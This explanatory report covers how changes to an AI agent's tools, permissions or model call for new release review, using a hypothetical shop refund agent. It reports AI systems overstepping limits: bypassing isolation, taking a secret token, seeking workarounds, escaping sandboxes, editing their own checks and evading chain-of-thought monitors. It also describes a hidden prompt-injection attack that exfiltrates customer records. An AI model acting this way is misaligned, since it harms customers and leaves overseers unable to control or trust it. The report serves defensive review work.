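# Release review when an AI agent's tool permissions or underlying model change

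## What can change in an approved AI agent, and what does a release review check?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, issues a refund or runs code. Anthropic describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person to decide something. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customer requests and fill in forms.

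Software companies normally put a new feature through a release review, the tests and approvals it must pass before it reaches users. An AI agent gets this review when it first launches. Its model, tools or job may change later, often one at a time and often without anyone treating the change as a launch. Whether such a change needs the same review as a new feature depends on what the first review established.

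### The parts of an agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads orders, customer mail, customer records and the shop's policy documents. It drafts replies for staff to send and issues refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. The shop reviewed and approved the agent before launch.

The agent runs on a model version, which is a fixed set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and settings. The shop's software requests the model by name, using either a pinned version, which always refers to the same model, or an alias, which the provider can later point to a different model. The shop has also written instructions in ordinary prose covering the agent's role, the refund policy and the tone to take with customers.

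Each tool has a permission that sets what a call to it may read, change or spend, and whether a person must approve the call first. The refund tool's permission caps refunds at $50 and requires no approval below that. In Anthropic's apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

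Permissions can enforce limits that instructions cannot. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that written guidance is only text that the model sees, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. If the shop only writes "never refund more than $50" in the instructions, the model may misapply the rule, or a persistent customer may persuade it to make an exception. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50, the model cannot issue a larger one, but two $40 refunds on the same order would still go through unless the system also checks the total refunded per order.

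The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and checks what it does. Anthropic's account of how agents work limits the term to the instructions and guardrails, though elsewhere the company also includes the tools and the working loop. Gertler and colleagues use it for everything between the model's weights and the outside world, and divide it into eight components. They list permissions separately from sandboxing, which sets technical limits on the files, networks and processes an agent's code can reach, because either can fail without the other. For example, an agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete work it had no authority to delete.

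Changing the harness can alter results substantially even when the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 app-development tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. That is a difference between one task and six, too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably. They also cite a larger comparison, over 169 software tasks, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect safety results. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised some third-party systems. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' propensity to attack infrastructure outside their assignment could be more than a hundred times lower under the production harness and instructions than in the research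 set-up. That ratio comes from one evaluation and would be a poor estimate of the effect in general.

The last part is scope, which covers the tasks, users, data, running time and degree of human approval under which the agent works. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. The shop can make the refund agent much more autonomous by checking its work less often, without changing its action-space.

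### What an ordinary feature review checks

Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that changes an application in a way people outside the company can see. By that definition, Google sometimes made up to 70 launches a week. A dedicated team of engineers audited new services, took developers through a checklist and approved the launches it judged safe.

Suppose the shop had built an ordinary "refund my order" button instead of an agent. Someone would first state the feature's purpose and name its owner. Security engineers would then review the design and the code. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes a security design review, a code audit, authentication and spam risk. It has no privacy heading, but a company writing such a checklist now would very likely add one. A privacy check would cover which personal data the button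 uses, who else can see them and how long the shop keeps them. Testers would check that the system can handle heavy traffic and would follow an order from the click to the returned money. A responsible person would approve the release. The team would release the button to a few users first, which engineers call a canary, and keep the old version ready for rollback. Google's installation tools roll a new server back automatically if it fails its trial period.

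Google used an almost trivial checklist, instead of the full review, for launching features that needed no new server programs and added less than 10% to traffic. By 2008, such launches made up 30% of reviews. Google simplified these reviews because engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome.

### Why an agent strains that process

This kind of review assumes that a feature's behaviour is in its code. If a developer raises the button's limit from $50 to $500, the reviewer can see the change in the code and confirm it with a test. But no line of the refund agent's code determines whether a jacket with a loose seam counts as faulty. The model decides that each time from the instructions, the policy document and the customer's letter. When someone changes the model's name in a configuration file, the reviewer can see the new name but can't tell from it which refunds will come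 out differently.

Google's definition, read literally, would not count that replacement as a launch, because it adds no new code. The replacement would also pass the old test for a low-risk change, because it needs no new server program and brings hardly any traffic. Google wrote those rules mainly to prevent outages and overload, long before anyone ran language-model agents, and its engineers put configuration files through version control and code review. Even so, a canary release monitored only for crashes would miss a model that grants the wrong refunds in polite, well-formed replies, so someone has to build a check for the refunds themselves.

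The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against treating changes to instructions as low-risk because no code changes, and so skipping evaluation and gradual rollout. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* adds that model upgrades and new tools have business effects that a purely technical review misses. If a new model interprets "reasonable wear" more generously than the old one, it has in effect changed the shop's refund policy, and an engineer may not be the right person to approve that.

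The same model upgrade can have a much larger effect in one agent harness than in another. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports a test of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with its successor, Opus 4.6. One agent went from 76.8% to 75.6%, a difference small enough to be noise, while another went from 78.0% to 71.2%. Two agents are too few to show that newer models are worse. A plausible reason for the uneven effect, given in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), is that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, and these go out of date as models improve. The *AgentSPEX* test does not establish that this was the cause.

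A permission change can be as small as switching "needs approval" to "always allow", and the usual inventories of software components don't help reviewers catch it. Dutta and Moharir (2026) observe in *AgentRiskBOM* that such an inventory may show that an agent includes a browser library but not whether it can send an external email without approval. They propose a structured record of what an agent may do, with questions for reviewers such as what it can do without a human, which outside systems it can affect and what sensitive data it can see or remember. They made 33 deliberate changes to such records for 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified the type of change every time. This is encouraging, but they made the changes in the records themselves, and the program would miss a permission that someone widened without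 updating the record.

For agent rollbacks, AWS recommends restoring a configuration that the team has designated as known-good rather than the previous version, which may have shipped only an hour earlier. It sets a target of under five minutes for the rollback. Restoring the configuration corrects the agent's future behaviour but does not undo emails it has already sent or refunds it has already issued.

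### One combination, and three proposals to change it

An approval rests on evidence from particular runs of a particular agent. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that test findings depend on the version and environment tested, the property in question, how success is judged and how many attempts the agent gets. Jia'an Liu reaches a similar view in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University, which argues that evaluating the model alone is insufficient and that evaluation should cover the whole system of model, tools, memory, permissions, control loop and recovery procedures. An approval therefore covers one combination of model, tools and scope. It may hold for another combination, but the original evidence cannot establish that.

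Suppose the agent agreed with experienced staff on 480 of the 500 past requests replayed in the shop's first review. The shop is now considering three proposals.

| Proposed change | What changes | What stays the same | Gap in the first review's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent send email to any address | A tool and its permission | Model version and job | The agent had no means of sending anything during the tests |
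| Move the agent to a newer model | Model version | Tools, permissions and job | All 480 agreements came from the old model |
| Run it all day without staff checking its work | Scope | Model version, refund tool and $50 limit | Staff were there to catch bad drafts before customers saw them |

Some of the earlier evidence still applies. If the payment system enforces the $50 ceiling, a test of that ceiling remains valid under the newer model, because the model plays no part in enforcing it. The 480 figure may still describe the agent's judgement on a night shift if the night's requests resemble the old ones, but it doesn't show what happens to the other 20 cases when nobody is watching.

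The proposals also overlap more than the table suggests. Staff currently send every reply, so if they stop checking the agent's work, either its drafts pile up unsent or the agent gets permission to send them. A change that managers describe as longer hours therefore also lets the agent write to customers directly.

### Who makes the change

All three proposals come from the operator (IMDA's "deployer"), the organisation that runs the agent. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions, grants the permissions and sets the scope, so it can at least send its proposals to its own reviewers, but other parties can alter the agent from outside.

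The model provider releases new versions and retires old ones. If the shop requests its model through an alias, the model may change without the shop doing anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for overseeing agents inside institutions, notes that a provider's release is not a change event within the institution, so it does not trigger traditional change control.

A tool supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hosted model prepared a call to an artificial tool and left the recipient blank, which under the tool's current description meant a safe default recipient. While the call waited for permission, an update changed the default to a different, protected recipient. The software kept the call as the model had written it, and all 12 calls held this way took effect on the new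 recipient. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or the update was compatible, the calls went to the safe recipient, and two runs with strict checking stopped without acting. The experiment is small and synthetic, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. In a "rug pull", an attacker deliberately changes a tool after someone has vetted it, while the tool is still trusted.

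Users change agents as well. In products that let people switch on tools and set permissions, an employee who tires of approval requests can choose "always allow", and their agent can then do more without approval than a colleague's. Some coding agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first relaxes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit looks minor when a reviewer sees it separately.

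For this reason they want operators to record not only what shipped at release but also which parts may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any material change during the run, and the state at the end. Some companies assign a particular team to monitor changes. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore makes the developers of its report-drafting agents responsible for tracking model changes and putting them through standard change management, so that the agents' users don't have to spot the changes themselves.

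## How does a new tool or a wider permission change the risk?

The shop's first proposal is to let its refund agent send email to any address. The model would judge the same letters as before, but a mistake could do more damage. At present, if the agent misreads a letter, it writes a bad draft that staff may catch, or issues a mistaken refund of at most $50. With the new tool, an agent that misreads a letter could email one customer's home address to another customer.

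The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software security risks, calls this weakness excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output. A reviewer can therefore assess it without first deciding whether a bad instruction, a poor model or an attacker is the most likely cause.

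Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP compared practitioners' rankings with thousands of real incidents, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending hard against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it.

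### More functions, broader rights, fewer approvals

OWASP names three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An operator can introduce any of them after launch by adding a function, widening an existing function's permissions or removing an approval step.

Developers often give agents extra functions by accident, because suppliers sell tools in packages. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks an extension that can also modify and delete them. A tool that runs shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer, is a more extreme case. The developer may add it only so that the agent can write a file, but the agent can then run any other command too. OWASP recommends building a tool that only writes the file.

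Agents often use functions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on *ToolPrivBench*, a benchmark of invented tasks, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. The researchers checked that the lower-privilege tools could do the job, so that using a higher-privilege one would reflect preference, not need. According to the summary in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often chose the higher-privilege tools, and did so more after a temporary failure.

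*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of the same tendency in ordinary use with no attacker, identifies some of the reasons. When a request names several targets, a model may pick one tool that covers them all instead of calling a narrow tool several times. When the narrow tool lacks an optional feature, a model may use a broader tool as if the gap authorized it. If the shop's mail package includes a "forward all" function, a reviewer should therefore assume the agent will sometimes call it.

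A wider permission on an existing tool is harder to notice than a new tool. If the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, the agent keeps the same tool and instructions, but its worst single mistake can cost ten times as much. The agent will also decide claims on expensive goods that staff used to handle, and dishonest customers will have more to gain by fooling it.

The permission may also be set in a system that the agent's developers rarely look at. OWASP describes a tool that is meant only to read a database but logs in with an account that can also add, change and delete entries. It also describes one that is meant to serve a single user but connects through an account with access to every user's files. The shop's record lookup could have the same fault. The agent would call it the same way whether it could open every customer's record or only that of the customer who wrote in.

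Removing an approval doesn't change the agent's functions or rights, but mistakes that a person used to catch now take effect. In the shop's first review, the agent disagreed with experienced staff on 20 of 500 requests. Suppose all 20 were mistakes and staff checking the drafts would catch 15. Five would reach customers with the check in place and 20 without it, even though the agent hasn't changed.

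Approvals take staff time, and officials disagree about how many agencies can manage. MeriTalk (2026) reported that at a Washington conference in October 2026, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. If Rojas is right about staffing, agencies will have to rely more on limiting agents' functions and permissions.

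OWASP's main example shows how the three causes interact. An assistant that summarises a user's mail has a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. A plugin that could only read mail, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented the theft. An agent with all three protections can lose one and still be safe from this attack. Removing the last one may look as minor as removing the first, so a reviewer needs to know which protections are still in place.

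### Why tools combine

The refund agent has four reading tools and two acting tools, one for drafts and one for refunds. Any reading tool can supply the information or instruction behind any action, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of reading and acting tools. Adding the email tool, a third acting tool, would bring the number to 4 × 3 = 12. The table gives a plausible bad outcome for each pair.

| The agent reads | Then drafts a reply | Then issues a refund | Then emails any address (new) |
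|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Quotes the wrong order; staff may catch it | Refunds the wrong order, up to $50 | Sends a purchase history to an outsider |
| Customer mail | Accepts a false claim; staff may catch it | Obeys a refund instruction hidden in a letter | Sends whatever a hidden instruction asks for |
| Customer records | Includes another customer's details; staff may catch it | Refunds a customer who is not entitled to it | Sends names and addresses to an outsider |
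| Policy documents | Misstates the policy; staff may catch it | Refunds outside the policy | Sends out an internal document, probably with little harm |

A new reading tool, such as one for warehouse stock, would bring the total to 5 × 2 = 10 pairs. Each new tool adds as many pairs as there are existing tools of the other kind. If the agent could read only the policy documents, the email tool would add just one pair, and a fairly harmless one. So a supplier's assurance that its email tool is safe doesn't show that it is safe for this shop.

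The count is useful as a list of things to check, but it is a poor risk score. Agents can also read two sources before acting, for example a letter and then a customer record. The present agent has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 such sequences. The email tool would raise that to 36 and the stock tool to 40, which reverses the ranking of the two tools. Most of these sequences are harmless, and the shop needs to find the few that aren't.

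In one harmful case, an attacker writes to a shop about a torn jacket and adds a paragraph, in white text on a white background, telling the shop's AI assistant to look up recent customers and send their details to an "audit" address. The assistant opens the letter as part of its job, then calls the records tool, which it could already use, and the email tool, which it has just been allowed to use. Each call is permitted, but together they send customer records to an outsider.

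Separate reviews of the two tools would probably miss this route. The launch review would have approved the records tool because it can only read and the agent could not send anything out. A review of the email tool would check its login, attachment handling and sending limits. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a system authorizes each call correctly but the sequence has a combined effect that no tool's policy was meant to allow. It proposes combining the policies of all the tools in a chain, keeping only the permissions they share, and rejecting any path that exceeds them.

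The shop might instead limit the email tool to addresses already on file, but an attacker could get an address on file by placing a small order. The shop would also have to limit the records tool to the customer whose request is open, so that the attacker could obtain at most their own details.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

Reviewers can't trace every sequence, but two rules of thumb from 2025 give them a shorter check. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that a language model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent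 may therefore be able to direct it, and if the agent has the other two abilities, it can fetch private data and send it out.

Willison points out that loading an image from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, can send stolen data out, so the external channel need not look like a messaging tool. One product can also supply all three elements. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools from different suppliers. The server could read public issue reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed code changes that exposed that code.

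The shop's present agent has access to private data and untrusted mail but can't send data out on its own, because staff send every reply. The email tool would let it do so, completing the trifecta. Willison is not satisfied with filters that claim to detect injected instructions, and calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If an attacker can keep trying and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success.

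Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. Meta says an agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and requires supervision, such as human approval.

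Issuing a refund changes the state of the shop's accounts, so the present agent already has all three properties in Meta's rule, even without the email tool. It passes Willison's test, because a refund is an unlikely way to leak customer records, but it fails Meta's, because an instruction hidden in a letter could trigger a refund that nobody checks. The $50 cap limits the damage from each refund. The shop may reasonably accept that risk, but Meta's rule at least requires it to decide whether to.

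The email assistant in Meta's example can comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without sensitive data, or getting a person's approval before sending to anyone outside a trusted list. A refund agent has to read strangers' letters and look up their orders, so it can realistically comply only through controls on its actions.

One objection to both tests is that they rule out much of what businesses want. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how far the trifecta restricts the uses of agents, since its ingredients include ordinary things like invoices, customer emails and supplier documents. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses won't fit its rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The danger is just as great in these cases, but operators will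 be tempted to grant the third property anyway. An approval step that people click through would satisfy the rule on paper, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as a way for a compliant design to fail.

Both tests also cover only attacks. An internal coding agent that reads only trusted material and can change live systems complies with Meta's rule, but it could still delete a database by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers its rule does not cover, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

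The tests also give yes-or-no answers, so they work well for detecting the email tool but miss changes of degree. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 doesn't change the answer on either test, and neither does widening the records tool from one customer to all customers.

### Measurements of added tools and privileges

Few experiments measure what happens to attacks when an agent has more or fewer tools. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) includes a small pilot in which an agent running on a Qwen model received injected instructions in its tool results. An attack counted as successful if it changed the simulated environment, and each set-up was run 108 times. In the plain set-up, 14.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.3% when the model wrote code to call its tools, a difference within the noise. No attack succeeded when a separate program, called a router, chose a subset of about 2.4 tools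 for each task.

The result was zero because so few tools were exposed that the agent usually couldn't call the ones the attacker needed. This supports removing unnecessary tools more strongly than it supports any general rate, because the pilot used six tasks and only one style of attack text worked. The researchers also fooled a router built on a language model by adding an attacker's tool whose description told the reader to "ALWAYS" select it. The router exposed that tool in all 39 tasks, though two softer wordings never worked on it. The researchers conclude that no router's output should be treated as an authorization decision.

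More tools do not always make an attack easier. In *SEAL* (2026), an attack tuned on an agent with three tools failed against an agent with 20, but it often succeeded once the attackers retuned it for the larger set.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports a larger test of agents that hold powerful privileges. The test ran four models on 100 ordinary requests, each paired with five injected attacks, for 500 attack cases per model in each of two modes. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent decided each step as it went along, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, and success rates depend heavily on the model version, so the figures don't predict what the refund agent would do. The test also did not run the same agents with fewer privileges for comparison.

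One of its secondary findings was that models were more likely to be wary of attacks involving critical privileges, such as destroying data or disrupting infrastructure, especially when the models planned first. The email proposal involves an action that looks routine, so a shop probably shouldn't rely on the model to hesitate over it.

These tests and the two benchmarks of over-privileged choices give good reason to think that an unneeded tool adds risk, but they don't measure how much risk each additional tool adds. None of them compares a deployed agent's harmful actions before and after it gets one new tool, which is the comparison an operator would most want.

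### How access widens without a release

The discussion so far covers only changes that someone proposes. Access can also grow without a proposal, and then nobody thinks to trace the new combinations.

An agent may inherit the rights of the person it works for. Employees often collect access as they move between jobs, and an agent that logs in as an employee can use all of it, including rights the employee has forgotten. Rojas told the Washington conference, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." An agent with its own account doesn't gain access when a manager is promoted.

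Personal computers raise a similar problem. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a dispute over Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse read notifications on his Mac, including messages, without permission. Meta's spokesperson said the integration was "entirely opt-in" and that users had to turn on both Full Disk Access, a broad Apple setting, and a connector in Muse. Aten denied granting either. In October, Apple said it would add controls because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding.

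An agent can also keep access it no longer needs. OWASP gives the example of a plugin that developers tried and replaced with a better one, but left available to the agent. The same can happen with a password or access key that a team creates for a short project and never cancels. If the shop once tested a marketing tool that could send newsletters, and the agent can still call it, the agent already has an external channel, whatever the shop decides about the email proposal. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, so cancelling its access late doesn't undo everything.

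A supplier can widen an agent's access by changing a tool after the operator has approved it, which is called a rug pull. Changing the description may be enough, because models choose tools by reading their names and descriptions, and with MCP the agent usually fetches that text from the supplier's server. In experiments with three models, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that manipulated names and descriptions led the models to call a malicious tool in an average of 59% of runs in the main condition, though they usually still finished the user's task. An operator can keep a copy of the approved description and block the tool if the text changes, but that check would miss a supplier who changes only what the server does with each call.

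Finally, users and providers can switch off some approvals. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on several plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In that mode the agent asks its user for fewer approvals. Users of other products reduce approvals themselves when they choose "always allow".

### The Muse keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in late September 2026. The agent agreed to sell a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening. According to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, Muse told Robb that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

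Reports disagree about the price. Mint (2026) says Muse accepted a $600 offer. NDTV Profit, working from the screenshots, says Robb had listed the keyboard at CA$15, and Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, says the agent accepted CA$10. The $600 figure is probably a mistake, since the lower figures fit Robb's complaint that Muse had "agreed a lowball price". The Associated Press reported that, for a separate item, Muse appeared to suggest that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and that Meta acknowledged the error.

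Meta's first response focused on users. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that earlier investigations of similar reports had "consistently" found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed this, saying that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

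Both sides then looked at the activity together. Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls".

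Meta's statement and Robb's complaint can both be right. The permission worked as Meta had designed it, but it covered sending messages, and a message can accept an offer, disclose an address or invite a stranger to someone's home. Meta describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases, but Robb's single choice let the agent make similarly serious commitments through chat. No developer released anything that day, so a release review would not have caught the problem. Meta could have caught it when reviewing the permission prompt, by asking what the agent could do with everything else it knew once a user had pressed "Allow Always".

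According to Robb, Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which would help users who read it. Robb also told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. The agent said it would comply, but nothing outside the model enforces that rule. A separate approval step for giving out an address would enforce it.

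## How does a new model version change the risk when the tools stay the same?

The shop's second proposal is to move its refund agent to a newer model. The agent would keep its tools and $50 refund limit, and staff would still send every reply, so its recorded permissions would not change. Its behaviour could still change in four ways, and each needs a different check.

The new model may be able to use a permission that the old one was too weak to exploit. It may be more or less inclined to go beyond what a user asked for, and it may interpret the shop's instructions differently. The checks the shop built around the old model may also catch fewer of the new one's mistakes. One upgrade can reduce some of these risks and increase others, so a reviewer who hears that a new model is "safer" should ask which risks fell.

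### Abilities the old model lacked

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Sandbox Bench, which tests a model's attacks on 22 pieces of software of the kind used to confine agents, such as proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra defeated 10, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, defeated one. If an operator had tested a coding agent on Sol and found that it couldn't escape its sandbox, that result would be very weak evidence that the agent couldn't escape after a move to Astra, even though the sandbox was unchanged.

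The refund agent has a smaller version of the same problem if the payment system doesn't check the total refunded per order. A weak model might pass an $80 claim to staff, while a stronger one might work out that two $40 refunds would settle it. The gap existed when the shop approved the agent, but reviewers who only watched what the old model did would have missed it.

OpenAI found a comparable case in a simulation of its own engineering work. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found its secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not given Astra permission to take the token.

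A more capable model can raise the overall risk even when it behaves better. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, whom clients hire for more dangerous climbs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 still rates alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developers' or users' intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

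### How often OpenAI's models overstepped

OpenAI measured how often its models overstep by putting them in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI recorded misaligned outcomes, such as data leaks and unauthorized transactions.

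It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when an agent must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the overall rates and the rates for the categories that matter most to a shop. Each cell shows the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

| Outcome (without → with the policy) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
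|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 19.7 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 5.7 | 18.8 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 33.5 → 5.3 | 24.6 → 4.6 | 38.0 → 7.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 → 8.5 | 9.6 → 4.6 | 14.1 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Unauthorized external communication | 15.6 → 7.3 | 10.6 → 6.6 | 12.9 → 8.4 | 1.7 → 1.4 |

Moving from Sol to Astra clearly reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on the comparison. On its product page, OpenAI says Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal benchmark during training. In the table, the reduction is 82% without the confirmation policy and about 62% with it. An operator that uses the policy should expect a reduction closer to 62%.

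Replacing Terra with Sol raises the overall rate of overstepping from 13.5% to 18.8% without the policy and from 5.7% to 8.0% with it, an increase of about 40% either way. An operator could easily regard this change as an upgrade, because Sol is stronger on some tests. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5 and Terra 57.7. Luna scored lower still, at 55.7, yet it overstepped more than Terra. A model's ability therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it will overstep.

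A shop that already runs Terra with the confirmation policy would gain less from Astra than the headline figures suggest. Its rate of unauthorized transactions would fall only from 4.6% to 4.3%, and its rate of data exfiltration only from 4.6% to 4.5%. Most of the benefit would come from fewer unauthorized messages to outsiders. If the shop dropped the policy because Astra is the safer model, its rate of unauthorized transactions would rise to 6.8%, higher than with Terra and the policy.

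OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would overstep in ordinary work. It doesn't report task counts or margins of error for the rates, so small differences may be noise. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, and a company that writes its own policy may get a different result. The comparison is still useful because all four models were tested in the same kind of workplace.

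Another OpenAI test starts each run just after the model has met a restriction in a workplace task, such as an access-denied error. The correct response is to respect the restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on it. Most of the situations are low-stakes, and OpenAI left out the outer controls that would probably stop many of the workarounds. Even so, a model that looks for a way around about one restriction in five shouldn't be the only thing protecting customer records.

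Prompt injection resistance also improved. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The set of attacks was fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

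The comparison may also favour newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions typically do worse on the benchmark, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting scores for its older models that had been targeted. If Sol was a target and Astra was not, this tailoring explains part of the gap.

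### Better behaviour, but reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before acting, and OpenAI runs monitors that read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, sometimes nearly empty, and contain less incriminating information.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than Sol can. OpenAI told the models to reason in odd formats, such as alternating upper and lower case. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that control might be able to keep evidence out of its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

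Monitors that saw everything, the type OpenAI uses in production, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, although monitors that saw only the models' actions did better. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and conceal it, a specialized monitor with the full record caught almost every case, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the production system's most urgent alert. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests measure its ability to evade monitoring more than its inclination to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports both the loss of monitorability and the gains in alignment, and the company judged that the gains justified the release.

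The loss also weakens some of the evidence for those gains. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol. OpenAI's monitor judged the models from their chain of thought, so a model that wrote down less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The simulated workplaces are better evidence here because OpenAI counted what the models did.

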